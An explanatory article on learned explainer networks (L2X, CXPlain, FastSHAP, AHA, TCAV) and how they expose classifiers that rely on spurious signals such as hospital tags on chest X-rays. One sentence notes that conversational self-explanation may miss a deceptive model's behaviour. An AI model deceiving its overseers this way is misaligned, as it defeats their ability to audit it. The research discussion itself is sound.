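# Using One Neural Network to Explain Another and Find Unreliable Models

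## What a learned explainer is and what it is meant to catch

A learned explainer is a machine-learning model that describes what the output of another model, called the target, depends on. The target might label X-rays or steer a car. The explainer takes the same input as the target, sometimes along with a record of the target's internal computations, and returns the factors that influenced the output. Learned explainers belong to the field of explainable AI (XAI), which exists largely because the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to understand. Proponents mostly recommend learned explainers for finding faulty models, because a target that relies on a factor irrelevant to the answer has something wrong with it.

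### How a classifier can pass its test with the wrong rule

Most of the target models in this literature are classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, and output a probability for each of several categories. A classifier's input features are the raw numbers it receives, which for an image are the brightness and colour of every pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's. These intermediate results are called internal activations. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples, so nobody writes down the rule that leads from pixels to category. The developers then measure accuracy on a test set, a group of examples they kept out of training.

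Researchers usually make a test set by randomly splitting one collection of data, so it shares the training data's quirks. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes moved, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). More test pictures with the old layout could not have shown which rule the network had learned, because all three give the right answer every time. Location here is a spurious signal, a feature that goes with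 the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it.

### The pneumonia classifier and the hospital tag

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and kept a third, in Indiana, for outside testing. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on new images from those two and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

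Much of the difference comes from which hospital the pneumonia patients were in. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so Mount Sinai supplied about nine in ten of the pooled pneumonia cases. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets an AUC of 0.861. A separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95% of NIH test images. Heat maps, which colour the regions that contributed most to an output, showed that this second network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame. I think the pneumonia network's results on each hospital separately would settle the question.

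When tested on images from a single hospital, where identifying the hospital could not help its predictions, the model had an AUC of 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the score there is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885). A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. They kept the pneumonia rate at 5% in each group and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the trained network scored 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 at those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

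Describing this as a classifier that reads a hospital's token instead of the disease is a simplification. The real network did pick up some signs of illness, and the token was one of many clues to the hospital. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have fixed the problem.

Testing a model at another hospital can expose its reliance on a local tag, but it works less reliably when the spurious signal also appears at other hospitals. Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, cited in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), found that one network scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Because hospitals everywhere use drains, an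 outside test could produce good results even if the model did worst on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. An explanation that pointed to the drain would expose the problem without anyone having to think of the right test set.

### What an explainer produces

The most common kind of explanation is an attribution, a set of scores that measure how much each part of an input contributed to an output. For the tag-reading classifier, a correct attribution would give the corner of the image a high score and the lungs a low one. It would also be post hoc, meaning that it is made after training for a model that wasn't designed to be understood.

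An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the target's output depends on, which can be hard to establish. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a component of an image network that assigns weights to patches of the picture. On 62% of 200 chest X-rays, it favoured the corner where hospitals stamp text. Yet when they switched the component off in a diagnostic version of the network, only 5% of the diagnoses changed, and they changed no more often on the X-rays where it had favoured the corner. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information. The results are equally consistent with the component having little to do with the diagnosis, and a map of its weights cannot show which interpretation is correct.

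Many attribution methods explain each input from scratch. They run the target model on many altered copies of the input and use the changes in its output to work out which parts mattered. Two well-known examples, LIME and Kernel SHAP, need thousands of runs per input, according to *Learning to Explain* (2018). A learned explainer is a network that developers train beforehand on many inputs, so that it can score the parts of a new input in a single pass.

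A trained explainer can save a great deal of time. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares methods on a dataset with 13 input features, where SHAP took about a second per explanation and a trained explainer took 0.00015 seconds. The trained explainer's error was more than three times as large (0.007 against 0.0021). Developers must also train an explainer for each new target. Training the one in *Learn to Rank* (2026) took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors, and it saved time overall only after 1,200 to 19,000 explanations, depending on the method it is compared with. The speed lets someone checking a model explain every image in a large collection instead of a handful. The risk is that the explainer has learned what explanations generally look like and gets unusual cases wrong, and those cases matter in a search for faults.

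### Early proposals for a second network

In 2017 DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, launched a programme on explainable AI. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists among the programme's starting ideas that the methods then used for image captioning could train a second deep network to generate explanations. One funded team included Trevor Darrell at Berkeley and Kate Saenko at Boston University. In Boston University's *AI Research Seeks to Grow Trust between Humans and Computers*, Saenko said that the first network would perform its task while a second, with access to the first one's inputs and inner workings, would translate its choices into plain English. Her example was a self-driving car that stops at a shadow because it resembles a pothole. The second network would report the uncertainty and prompt the passenger for instructions.

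An explainer network may write fluent reasons that have nothing to do with the first network's computation. *Attentive Explanations* (2016) separated introspective explanations, which reflect how a network reached its decision, from justifications, which give evidence for the decision. "He is on a snowy hill wearing skis" justifies the label "skiing" whatever the network relied on. Only introspective explanations are useful for catching faults. A justification of the tag-reading classifier's correct answers would cite the cloudy patch in the lung, even though the classifier relied on the tag.

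Two papers from 2018 placed stricter requirements on the second network. In one, *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues attached an "explainer" to the middle layers of a trained target network, which they called the "performer". The explainer sorted the performer's activations into separate maps, each meant to respond to one part of an object, such as an animal's head. The explainer also had to rebuild the performer's later activations from its own, which limited how much it could leave out.

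Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, put numbers on the contributions. Their explainer breaks the target's score for an image $I$ into a sum:

$$\hat{y} \approx \alpha_1(I)\,y_1 + \alpha_2(I)\,y_2 + \dots + \alpha_n(I)\,y_n + b$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the target's score, $y_i$ is how strongly a ready-made detector finds visual concept $i$, $\alpha_i(I)$ is the weight the explainer gives that concept for this image, and $b$ is a constant. Each product is one concept's contribution. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides without using the correct labels. Chen and colleagues left the labels out on purpose because the explainer has to imitate the target even where the target is wrong. Training it to give correct answers would make it match the target less closely on the errors it should expose.

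The explainer's total can match the model's score even when its reasons differ from the model's. Chen and colleagues found that the explainer tended to attribute the whole score to a few concepts, and they had to guide it early in training with rough estimates of the proper weights. The explainer is also limited by its list of concepts. If the list has no detector for hospital tags, a tag's influence ends up in the unexplained remainder or is credited to something else.

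More recent explainers work on language models. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer ordinary questions about a model's internal activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes further training that left such an explainer with blind spots for particular concepts.

### Been Kim's aim: finding the unsafe system

Saenko presented her project as a way to build trust between people and machines. Been Kim, then a researcher at Google Brain, rejected that goal in a 2019 Quanta Magazine interview, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*. She argued that people are gullible and trust things easily, and that the purpose of interpretability is "to tell you if a system is not safe to use."

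She also did not ask for full understanding. She compared a neural network to a chainsaw. She does not fully understand how a chainsaw works, but its manual lists what to be careful of, and with that manual she would rather use the chainsaw than spend five hours with a handsaw she understands better. The analogy depends mostly on the manual, and somebody had to learn how chainsaws injure people before writing it. A newly trained network has no such manual. An explainer would have to supply the warnings, so it matters a good deal whether they are correct and complete.

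Kim worked on finished models because she doubted that their owners would accept replacements. Some researchers build models that people can understand from the start, but companies, including Google, were already using many models for important purposes, and nobody had designed those models to be understandable. She was therefore interested in methods for a model "that someone gave to you and that you can't change".

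Kim gave an example of how doctors might find a fault in a cancer classifier. They notice that it gives positive results for many images with a bluish tint, so they run her method, TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the output. The score for "blue" is high, which reveals a problem because the doctors judge that blue should not count. The doctors supply both the suspicion and the judgement, and Kim saw this as an advantage because specialists tend to have their own list of things to check.

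Kim also suggested using explanations to confirm that a model relies on the same signs as a doctor. This is weaker evidence, because a reviewer who sees the expected sign highlighted may approve the model without noticing that it also relies on something else. In a post for general readers, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech showed a heat map from a network that had correctly identified an enlarged heart. The heart scored high, as it should, but the word PORTABLE at the edge of the image did too. That label marks X-rays of patients too ill to leave their beds.

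In a later paper, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue for explanation by conversation, in which a language model teaches its user about itself. They concede that this may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and that methods that inspect a model's internals may suit safety-critical work better.

### Screening and certification

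Screening means looking for signs that a model is faulty, without claiming that a model that passes is sound. Peter Hankins discussed Kim's interview in *Explaining to humans*, a post on his blog Conscious Entities. He thought screening was far more practical than assuring reliability, even though the explainer may itself be opaque. He noted that screening can raise false alarms, since a feature that looks irrelevant may work for reasons people cannot grasp. He also worried that lawmakers would mistake explainers for a full solution and require them everywhere.

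Certification establishes, by proof or by statistical bound, that a model has a stated property. The property might be that no pixel change below a certain size can alter the diagnosis, or that the error rate among patients from a specified population stays under a given figure. A certificate covers only that property under those conditions, so the tag-reading classifier could hold a valid certificate of accuracy for the hospitals that supplied its training data.

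The usefulness of a learned explainer as a safety tool therefore depends on whether screening with it catches faulty models and on what certification can offer that screening cannot.

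## Networks trained to score the parts of an input

Developers cannot train an explainer network on correct attributions, because nobody knows in advance what the target's output depends on. Instead, they hide parts of many training inputs, run the target (or a copy of it that can handle missing parts) on what is left, and adjust the explainer, which sees the complete input, until its scores account for the outputs. The designs below differ mainly in what the scores must account for, and this affects which faults they can expose.

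A small example makes them easier to compare. Suppose a pneumonia classifier receives an X-ray with three features: a cloudy area in the lung (lung opacity, L), the outline of the heart (H) and the hospital's tag (T). Hiding the features in every combination gives eight outputs, each a probability of pneumonia:

| Visible features | none | L | H | T | L, H | L, T | H, T | L, H, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
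| Output | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The heart outline never affects the output. The opacity has some effect, but the tag alone brings the output most of the way to 0.80, so any useful explainer should rank the tag first.

### Choosing a few features that preserve the output

The explainer in *Learning to Explain*, called L2X, picks a fixed number of features, $k$, which the user sets. It should pick the set that best predicts the target's output. In the example, it should pick the tag when $k=1$, and the tag and the opacity when $k=2$.

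The formal goal is to maximise the mutual information between the selected features and the output, that is, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a large network nobody can compute this directly, so L2X trains two networks together on an approximation:

$$\max_{\theta,\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log g_\alpha(V_\theta \odot X,\ Y)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the input and $V_\theta$ is a mask from the first network, the selector, with values near one for the features it keeps and near zero for the rest. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature, so the unselected features become close to zero. The second network, $g_\alpha$, predicts the target's output $Y$ from what remains, and better predictions indicate a better selection. Training does not use the correct labels. It has to adjust the selection gradually, which a hard choice of features would not allow, so L2X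 uses a soft, slightly random mask during training and takes the $k$ highest scores afterwards.

The main test used a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with about 90% accuracy. L2X selected ten words from each review, which averaged 231 words. With all other words replaced by zeros, the network classified the reviews the same way as the full versions more than 90% of the time. In a test on images of handwritten 3s and 8s, a network given only four of the 49 patches in each image classified 95.8% of them the same way as the full images. On four artificial datasets in which the relevant features were known, L2X was the most accurate method on two and among the best on the other two. It was also faster than LIME and Kernel SHAP over 10,000 examples, even counting its training time.

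Human readers who saw only the ten words agreed with the target 84.4% of the time, excluding cases where the words seemed neutral. This is weak evidence that the method can find faults, because readers can do well when the words carry obvious sentiment. A faulty target may rely on words that mean nothing to readers, and a correct explanation would then lower their agreement with it.

It is also unclear which network L2X explains. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that $g_\alpha$ is in effect a surrogate, a copy of the target that accepts incomplete inputs. The mutual-information interpretation holds only if the surrogate's output equals the target's average output given the visible features. Because the selector and surrogate train together, the selector can encode the answer in its choice of features, a problem discussed in the later section on theory.

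### Predicting the rise in error

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, turned explanation into ordinary supervised learning. They first measure how much each feature helps the target on each training example, by hiding that feature and recording the rise in the target's error. They then train a second network to predict these measurements from the input. For feature $i$ the rise and its share of the total are

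$$\Delta\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon_{X\setminus\{i\}} - \varepsilon_X, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\Delta\varepsilon_i}{\sum_j \Delta\varepsilon_j}$$

where $\varepsilon_X$ is the error on the full input and $\varepsilon_{X\setminus\{i\}}$ the error without feature $i$.

If the patient in the example really has pneumonia, the usual classification error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to pneumonia. Hiding the tag lowers that probability from 0.80 to 0.30 and raises the error by 0.98. Hiding the opacity lowers it to 0.70 and raises the error by 0.13, and hiding the heart changes neither. The tag's share of the total increase in error is therefore 88%, and the opacity's is 12%.

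Preparing these measurements takes $N(p+1)$ runs of the target for $N$ examples with $p$ features, so 10,000 images divided into 49 regions need half a million runs. It also takes the correct labels, and Schwab and Karlen note that anyone who has these for the inputs of interest can skip the explainer and use the measured shares directly. A developer checking a model on a labelled test set can often do this. The explainer is more useful after release, when inputs arrive without labels.

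Hiding one feature at a time can underrate duplicated evidence. In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, many separate regions identified the hospital. If a target can identify the hospital from any of them, hiding one barely raises the error, so every region gets a low score. The method also has trouble with features that cause mistakes. If the tag pushed the target towards a wrong answer, hiding it would lower the error, so the measured rise would be negative.

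CXPlain's most distinctive feature is that it estimates its own uncertainty. It trains several explainers, each on a new training set drawn at random, with repeats, from the original one. The median of their scores becomes the attribution, and the spread between them gives an interval. *CXPlain* reports that, on handwritten digits, wider intervals went with larger mistakes in ranking pixels, even with a small group of explainers, and that larger groups strengthened the link. The intervals could help a reviewer decide which maps to ignore, but they can't reveal an error that all the explainers share, such as the blind spot for duplicates, because the explainers all learn from the same kind of measurement.

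To test accuracy, Schwab and Karlen hid the highest-scoring pixels in 100 test images per task and measured how much the target model's confidence fell. CXPlain was about as accurate as DeepSHAP, a fast approximation designed for neural networks, when explaining a classifier that told 8s from 3s. It was significantly more accurate than LIME when explaining one that told gorillas from zebras. It was much faster than LIME and SHAP on both tasks. In one gorilla picture, LIME and SHAP gave considerable importance to the wall behind the animal, while CXPlain gave almost all of it to the gorilla. The confidence measurements are better evidence of accuracy than how convincing a map looks, because a classifier can rely on the background.

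### Drawing a mask for each category

A third kind of explainer outputs a mask at the full resolution of the image, with values between 0 (delete this pixel) and 1 (keep it). Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, trained a network to draw a separate mask for each category the target knows. In training they combine the masks of the categories present in the picture and run the frozen target twice, once on the pixels inside the combined mask and once on everything outside it. Their loss has four parts:

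- a classification term, which is low when the target still gives the right labels from the pixels inside the mask;
- an entropy term, which is low when the target is as unsure as possible about the pixels outside it;
- an area term, which favours small masks but penalises any that fall below a set minimum or exceed a set maximum;
- a smoothness term, which penalises ragged edges.

The first two terms describe the target, while the last two describe a tidy explanation and could distort the search for faults. For example, if the target relied on a tiny metal token, the minimum area would push the mask to include pixels the target doesn't use.

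The first term also differs from Chen and colleagues' concept explainer in using the correct labels. Chen and colleagues left labels out of training so that their explainer would reproduce the target's mistakes. Stalder and colleagues wanted masks even for objects the target misses, and they assume the target is very accurate on its training data. A classifier that relies on hospital tags meets that assumption, so using the labels does not necessarily hide its reliance on the tags. The labels are a bigger problem when the target often misclassifies its training data.

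The separate masks work well. On test photographs containing a cat, the target gave "cat" an average probability of 73%. This fell to 61% when only the pixels in the cat mask were visible, and to 6% when only those in the dog mask were. RISE builds a map by running the target on many randomly masked copies of an image. The corresponding probabilities for its cat and dog maps were 50% and 42%, so the two maps mostly showed the same pixels. Stalder and colleagues left out two other methods that optimise a mask for each image because they were too slow.

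They also compared the masks with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. On one photo collection, with one target, the masks' pixel accuracy was 74.6%, against 70.5% for Grad-CAM, a common method that builds a coarse heat map from a network's late layers. On a larger collection, with another target, it was 65.3%, lower than the 70.4% an empty mask would have scored. Matching an outline is the wrong goal for screening, because if a classifier recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful mask has to include the tracks, which are outside the train's outline.

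In one picture of a train, the explainer's mask and all the competing methods included the tracks, and Stalder and colleagues suggest that an explainer can quickly reveal biases such as a classifier's linking tracks with trains. In another picture, the mask for "horse" spread onto some bars beneath the animal. They call this an inaccuracy, partly because most other methods highlighted only the horse, but they concede that the classifier may have linked bars with horses. The mask alone doesn't show whether the explainer or the classifier is at fault. Covering the bars and running the classifier again would test this directly.

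### The Shapley value

Hiding features one at a time misses the importance of features that duplicate each other, and a mask doesn't measure how much each part contributed. The Shapley value addresses both problems by considering every combination of features. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in a 1953 paper on dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Here the participants are the features, and the proceeds are the change in the target's output.

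Write $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are visible. Reveal the features one after another in some order, and credit each one with the change in output at the moment it appears. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With $d$ features in total, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

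where the sum runs over all sets without feature $i$ and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Three features have six orders:

| Order of appearance | Credit to L | Credit to H | Credit to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, H, T | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| L, T, H | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| H, L, T | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| H, T, L | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| T, L, H | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 |
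| T, H, L | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| **Average** | **0.15** | **0** | **0.55** |

In the first row, revealing L raises the output from 0.10 to 0.30, revealing H leaves it unchanged, and revealing T raises it to 0.80. The tag adds less when the opacity is already visible because their contributions overlap, and averaging over orders splits the overlap evenly between them.

The three values add up to 0.70, the difference between the full output (0.80) and the output with everything hidden (0.10). This property is called efficiency, or completeness. The tag accounts for 0.55 of the 0.70, nearly four fifths, so a reviewer who knows that a hospital tag isn't a sign of disease would flag the model.

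Computing Shapley values exactly requires considering every subset of the features, which is impractical for images. Three features have eight subsets, but an image divided into a 14 by 14 grid has $2^{196}$, or about $10^{59}$. Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets, but it has to start again for every image.

### Learning Shapley values without computing them

The obvious way to train a fast explainer is to compute Shapley values for many inputs and train a network to predict them. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) does this for text classifiers, using the most stable sampling method it tested to produce the training scores. Producing such a training set for large images would take a great deal of computation. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a way to train the explainer without precomputed Shapley values.

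The method starts from a 1988 result that gives the Shapley values as the solution to a fitting problem. The problem is to find one number per feature so that, for every subset $S$ of visible features, their numbers add up as closely as possible to the change in output, $v(S)-v(\emptyset)$. The fit minimizes squared error, with the subsets weighted in a particular way, and the numbers must satisfy efficiency.

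The X-ray example is small enough to check by hand. With three features, all six subsets that are neither empty nor full have equal weight. Call the unknown numbers $a$ for L, $b$ for H and $c$ for T. The squared errors are

$$(0.20-a)^2 + (0-b)^2 + (0.60-c)^2 + (0.20-a-b)^2 + (0.70-a-c)^2 + (0.60-b-c)^2$$

Efficiency requires $a+b+c=0.70$, so $a+b$ can be replaced by $0.70-c$, and likewise for the other pairs. The sum becomes

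$$(a-0.20)^2+(a-0.10)^2+2b^2+(c-0.60)^2+(c-0.50)^2$$

Each unknown can now be solved for separately. The minimum is at $a = 0.15$, halfway between 0.20 and 0.10, at $b = 0$, and at $c = 0.55$, halfway between 0.60 and 0.50. These are the same values as before, and they add up to 0.70.

FastSHAP replaces the three unknown numbers with the output of a network, $\phi_\theta(x,y)$, which takes an image $x$ and a category $y$ and returns a score for each feature. Its loss is

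$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\big(v_{x,y}(S) - v_{x,y}(\emptyset) - \textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\phi_\theta(x,y)_i\big)^2\Big]$$

The loss is the same squared error, averaged over images, categories and subsets. Each training step draws a few images and a few random subsets of each, compares the summed scores with the change in output, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Over many steps, these adjustments average out to those that the full loss would give. A network with the lowest possible loss produces the solution to the fitting problem, the Shapley values, for every image that could appear in training. Once trained, the network scores a new image in one pass, without using any subsets.

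The proof assumes enough data, a flexible enough network, training that finds the true minimum, and scores that satisfy efficiency. It also applies only to inputs from the distribution the explainer trained on. Jethani and colleagues can enforce efficiency by dividing any shortfall from the required total equally among the scores. They prove that this correction always brings the scores as a whole closer to the true values, although a single score can get worse. If a network returned 0.10, 0.02 and 0.46 in the example, the correction would add 0.04 to each, raising the score for the irrelevant heart outline from 0.02 to 0.06.

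On tables of data with between 12 and 96 features, Jethani and colleagues compared the results with near-exact Shapley values. Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy on three of the datasets, and the best alternative needed 200 to 500. Images have no such reference values, so they measured how often the model gave its original classification as they removed the highest-scoring regions step by step (exclusion, where lower is better) and as they started from nothing and added the highest-scoring regions first (inclusion, where higher is better). The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. "Surrogate" means that a copy of the target trained on incomplete images supplied the outputs.

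| Method | Exclusion | Inclusion | Minutes per 1,000 images | Minutes of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 694 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.64 | 0.78 | 454 | none |
| Kernel SHAP with surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 460 | 362 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.38 | none |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 538 |

FastSHAP, including its training, takes less computation than plain Kernel SHAP after about 1,500 images. It would take some two million images to achieve a saving over Grad-CAM, so the reason to choose FastSHAP over Grad-CAM has to be accuracy. Its lead on exclusion is clear here but almost disappears on a second collection (0.51 against 0.52). CXPlain, which did well in its own developers' tests, scores worse than Grad-CAM on both measures. The network used to evaluate the incomplete images had nearly the same training as FastSHAP's surrogate, which may have helped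 FastSHAP somewhat.

Researchers have since applied the idea to other kinds of model. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) trains a single explainer for networks whose inputs are whole functions, using Shapley values at several grid resolutions. *GRAIL* (2026) uses FastSHAP's loss for time series and reports explanations about 1,000 times faster than its exact method. The fast version does well on real data but is less faithful on artificial data with a weak signal. *GRAIL* keeps the exact method as its reference. *Verified SHAP* (2026) instead computes provable bounds on the exact values.

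### Training on the test itself

Exclusion and inclusion are versions of two standard scores, which most researchers call deletion and insertion. If explainers will be evaluated with these scores, developers might as well use the scores to train them. *Learn to Rank* does this with a method called Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA).

Both scores depend only on the order in which an attribution ranks the pixels. Deletion removes pixels from the highest-ranked down and averages the target's output over the steps. Insertion adds them to a blank picture in the same order and averages the output in the same way. In the X-ray example, deleting T, then L, then H gives outputs of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, an average of 0.17. Deleting L first and then T gives 0.70, 0.10 and 0.10, an average of 0.30. A lower deletion score is better, so ranking the tag first improves the score, but how far ahead the tag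 is has no effect.

Ordinary training can't adjust the scores through a ranking, because the order stays the same under small changes to the scores and then jumps when two of them swap places. AHA therefore uses a soft ranking, in which each region belongs partly to several ranks, depending on how close its score is to each of a series of evenly spaced values. The deletion step then removes the region partly, so the output changes smoothly with the scores and the explainer can learn by minimising deletion minus insertion. To save time and to stop the explainer from exploiting quirks of single pixels, AHA ranks the squares of a grid whose size and position vary at random, and it tries 16 removal steps per image instead of the full sequence.

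On 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, AHA had a deletion score of 0.138 and an insertion score of 0.611, taking 0.016 seconds per image. TIS, the strongest competitor that starts from scratch on each image, scored 0.142 and 0.638 in 1.2 seconds. MDA, which optimises the same two scores separately for every image, scored 0.156 and 0.611 in 13.6 seconds. AHA can also be trained for three more steps on the image being explained, which takes about half a second and improves its scores to 0.12 and 0.65, better than those of TIS and MDA.

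An explainer trained on a measure should do well on it, so *Learn to Rank* also includes other measures, and the results on those are closer. AHA came first on a measure that fills the gaps in the input so that their shape reveals less information, and second to MDA on a measure that accounts for the size of the scores.

A test of transfer between models raises a more serious doubt. An explainer trained for one image classifier and used unchanged on a second, related one had an insertion score 0.650 above its deletion score. The difference was 0.715 for the explainer trained for the second classifier, but only 0.624 for MDA, which worked directly on that classifier. *Learn to Rank* treats this as a strength, since accurate classifiers probably rely on similar parts of an object. But it also means that an explainer can score very well by knowing where the object is. Average scores over ordinary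 photographs therefore give little information about a classifier's faults, which are the places where it departs from what accurate classifiers usually do.

In one small experiment, researchers retrained a classifier after adding a white circle to every training picture of sunglasses. The retrained classifier recognised all the sunglasses pictures that had a circle. An explainer trained for the original classifier highlighted the usual features and missed the circle, but after a few extra training steps on the image with the retrained classifier, it highlighted the circle instead. The experiment provides only example maps and no detection rate, but it suggests that the old explainer's first map isn't safe to use after any retraining of the target model.

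### What replaces a removed feature

All these methods hide features, but a network with a fixed number of inputs can't leave one out, so each hidden feature needs a replacement. The choice of replacement can change the answer completely. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three common options. The first is a fixed reference, such as a black or average-coloured image. The second, called marginal, uses values from other examples chosen at random and averages the outputs. The third, called conditional, does the same but uses only values that fit with the features still visible. The marginal and conditional options are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. A spurious signal is by definition correlated with something else, so the two options may disagree about it.

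A simpler classifier shows how much this matters. Suppose it ignores the lung and outputs 0.70 if the tag is present and 0.10 if not. Suppose also that opacity and tag always occur together in the data, in half of the images. The Shapley values for an image with both are:

| Replacement for a hidden feature | Opacity | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference without a tag | 0 | 0.60 |
| Fixed reference with a tag | 0 | 0 |
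| Random values from other images (marginal) | 0 | 0.30 |
| Values that fit the visible features (conditional) | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In the last row, the opacity gets half the credit even though the classifier never uses it. When only the opacity is visible, the conditional method infers that a tag is present too, and the output is 0.70 either way. A reviewer would see the lung highlighted as strongly as the tag and might well approve the model. FastSHAP's surrogate approximates the conditional option by default. Jethani and colleagues defend this as showing which features carry the information the model uses, rather than which ones enter its calculation. That is reasonable to want to know, but identifying the features that enter the calculation is what exposes this fault. FastSHAP also works with the other options at about the same accuracy, so a user looking for spurious signals can change the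 setting.

The marginal option runs the target on images with an opacity and no tag, which never occur in the data. Networks can behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data, so some of the resulting score may reflect the strangeness of the image. Training a surrogate on incomplete inputs avoids this problem, but the scores then explain the surrogate instead of the target.

A fixed reference is the simplest option and the easiest to get wrong. L2X uses zeros, which are the same as empty background in pictures of white digits on black. A 3 differs from an 8 partly because it lacks the strokes on the left, but hiding a patch there changes nothing. The choice of fill can also reverse a comparison between methods. In the detailed results of *Learn to Rank*, MDA has a slightly better insertion score than AHA when the blank picture is black or average-coloured (0.577 against 0.569 for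 black), but AHA scores better when it is a blurred copy of the original (0.666 against 0.656).

No method can avoid this choice by using no reference. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that requiring scores to add up to the output, without subtracting a baseline, leads to a contradiction. If a model outputs 0.10 for every input, none of its features has any effect, so every score should be zero, yet the scores would have to add up to 0.10. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to state the replacement whenever they publish an attribution. For a chest X-ray classifier, that would include saying whether the reference image had a hospital tag in its corner.

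## Explanations in human concepts and in words

An attribution map scores an image's pixels or regions, and the reviewer has to work out what the scores mean. If a map of a chest X-ray is brightest in one corner, the classifier may be relying on the hospital's tag, the text beside it or the dark background. Each map covers only one image, so the reviewer needs many maps to draw a conclusion about the classifier as a whole. Other explainers give their results in terms that people already use, either as a score for a named concept or as a sentence.

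### Measuring the effect of a concept

TCAV, the method in Kim's example of the cancer classifier, is short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. It scores a concept's effect across a whole category of images. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed it for users with little knowledge of machine learning. The part that learns is small, just a linear classifier trained on the target's internal activations. A reviewer who suspects that a pneumonia classifier relies on hospital tags would proceed as follows:

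1. Collect a few dozen images that show the concept (here, tags) and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the target and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its boundary is flat, and the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the tag images, is the concept activation vector (CAV).
4. For each pneumonia X-ray, calculate whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the target's output for pneumonia.

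The quantity in the last step is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $l$ for image $x$, and $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into an output for category $k$. The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast that output changes with each activation, and $v_C^l$ is the CAV for concept $C$, scaled to length one. Suppose the layer has only two activations and the CAV is $(0.6, 0.8)$. If an image's gradient is $(2, -1)$, the dot product is $2\times0.6 - 1\times0.8 = 0.4$, so a step towards "tag" raises the output. If the gradient is $(1, -1)$, the dot product is $-0.2$, so the step lowers the output.

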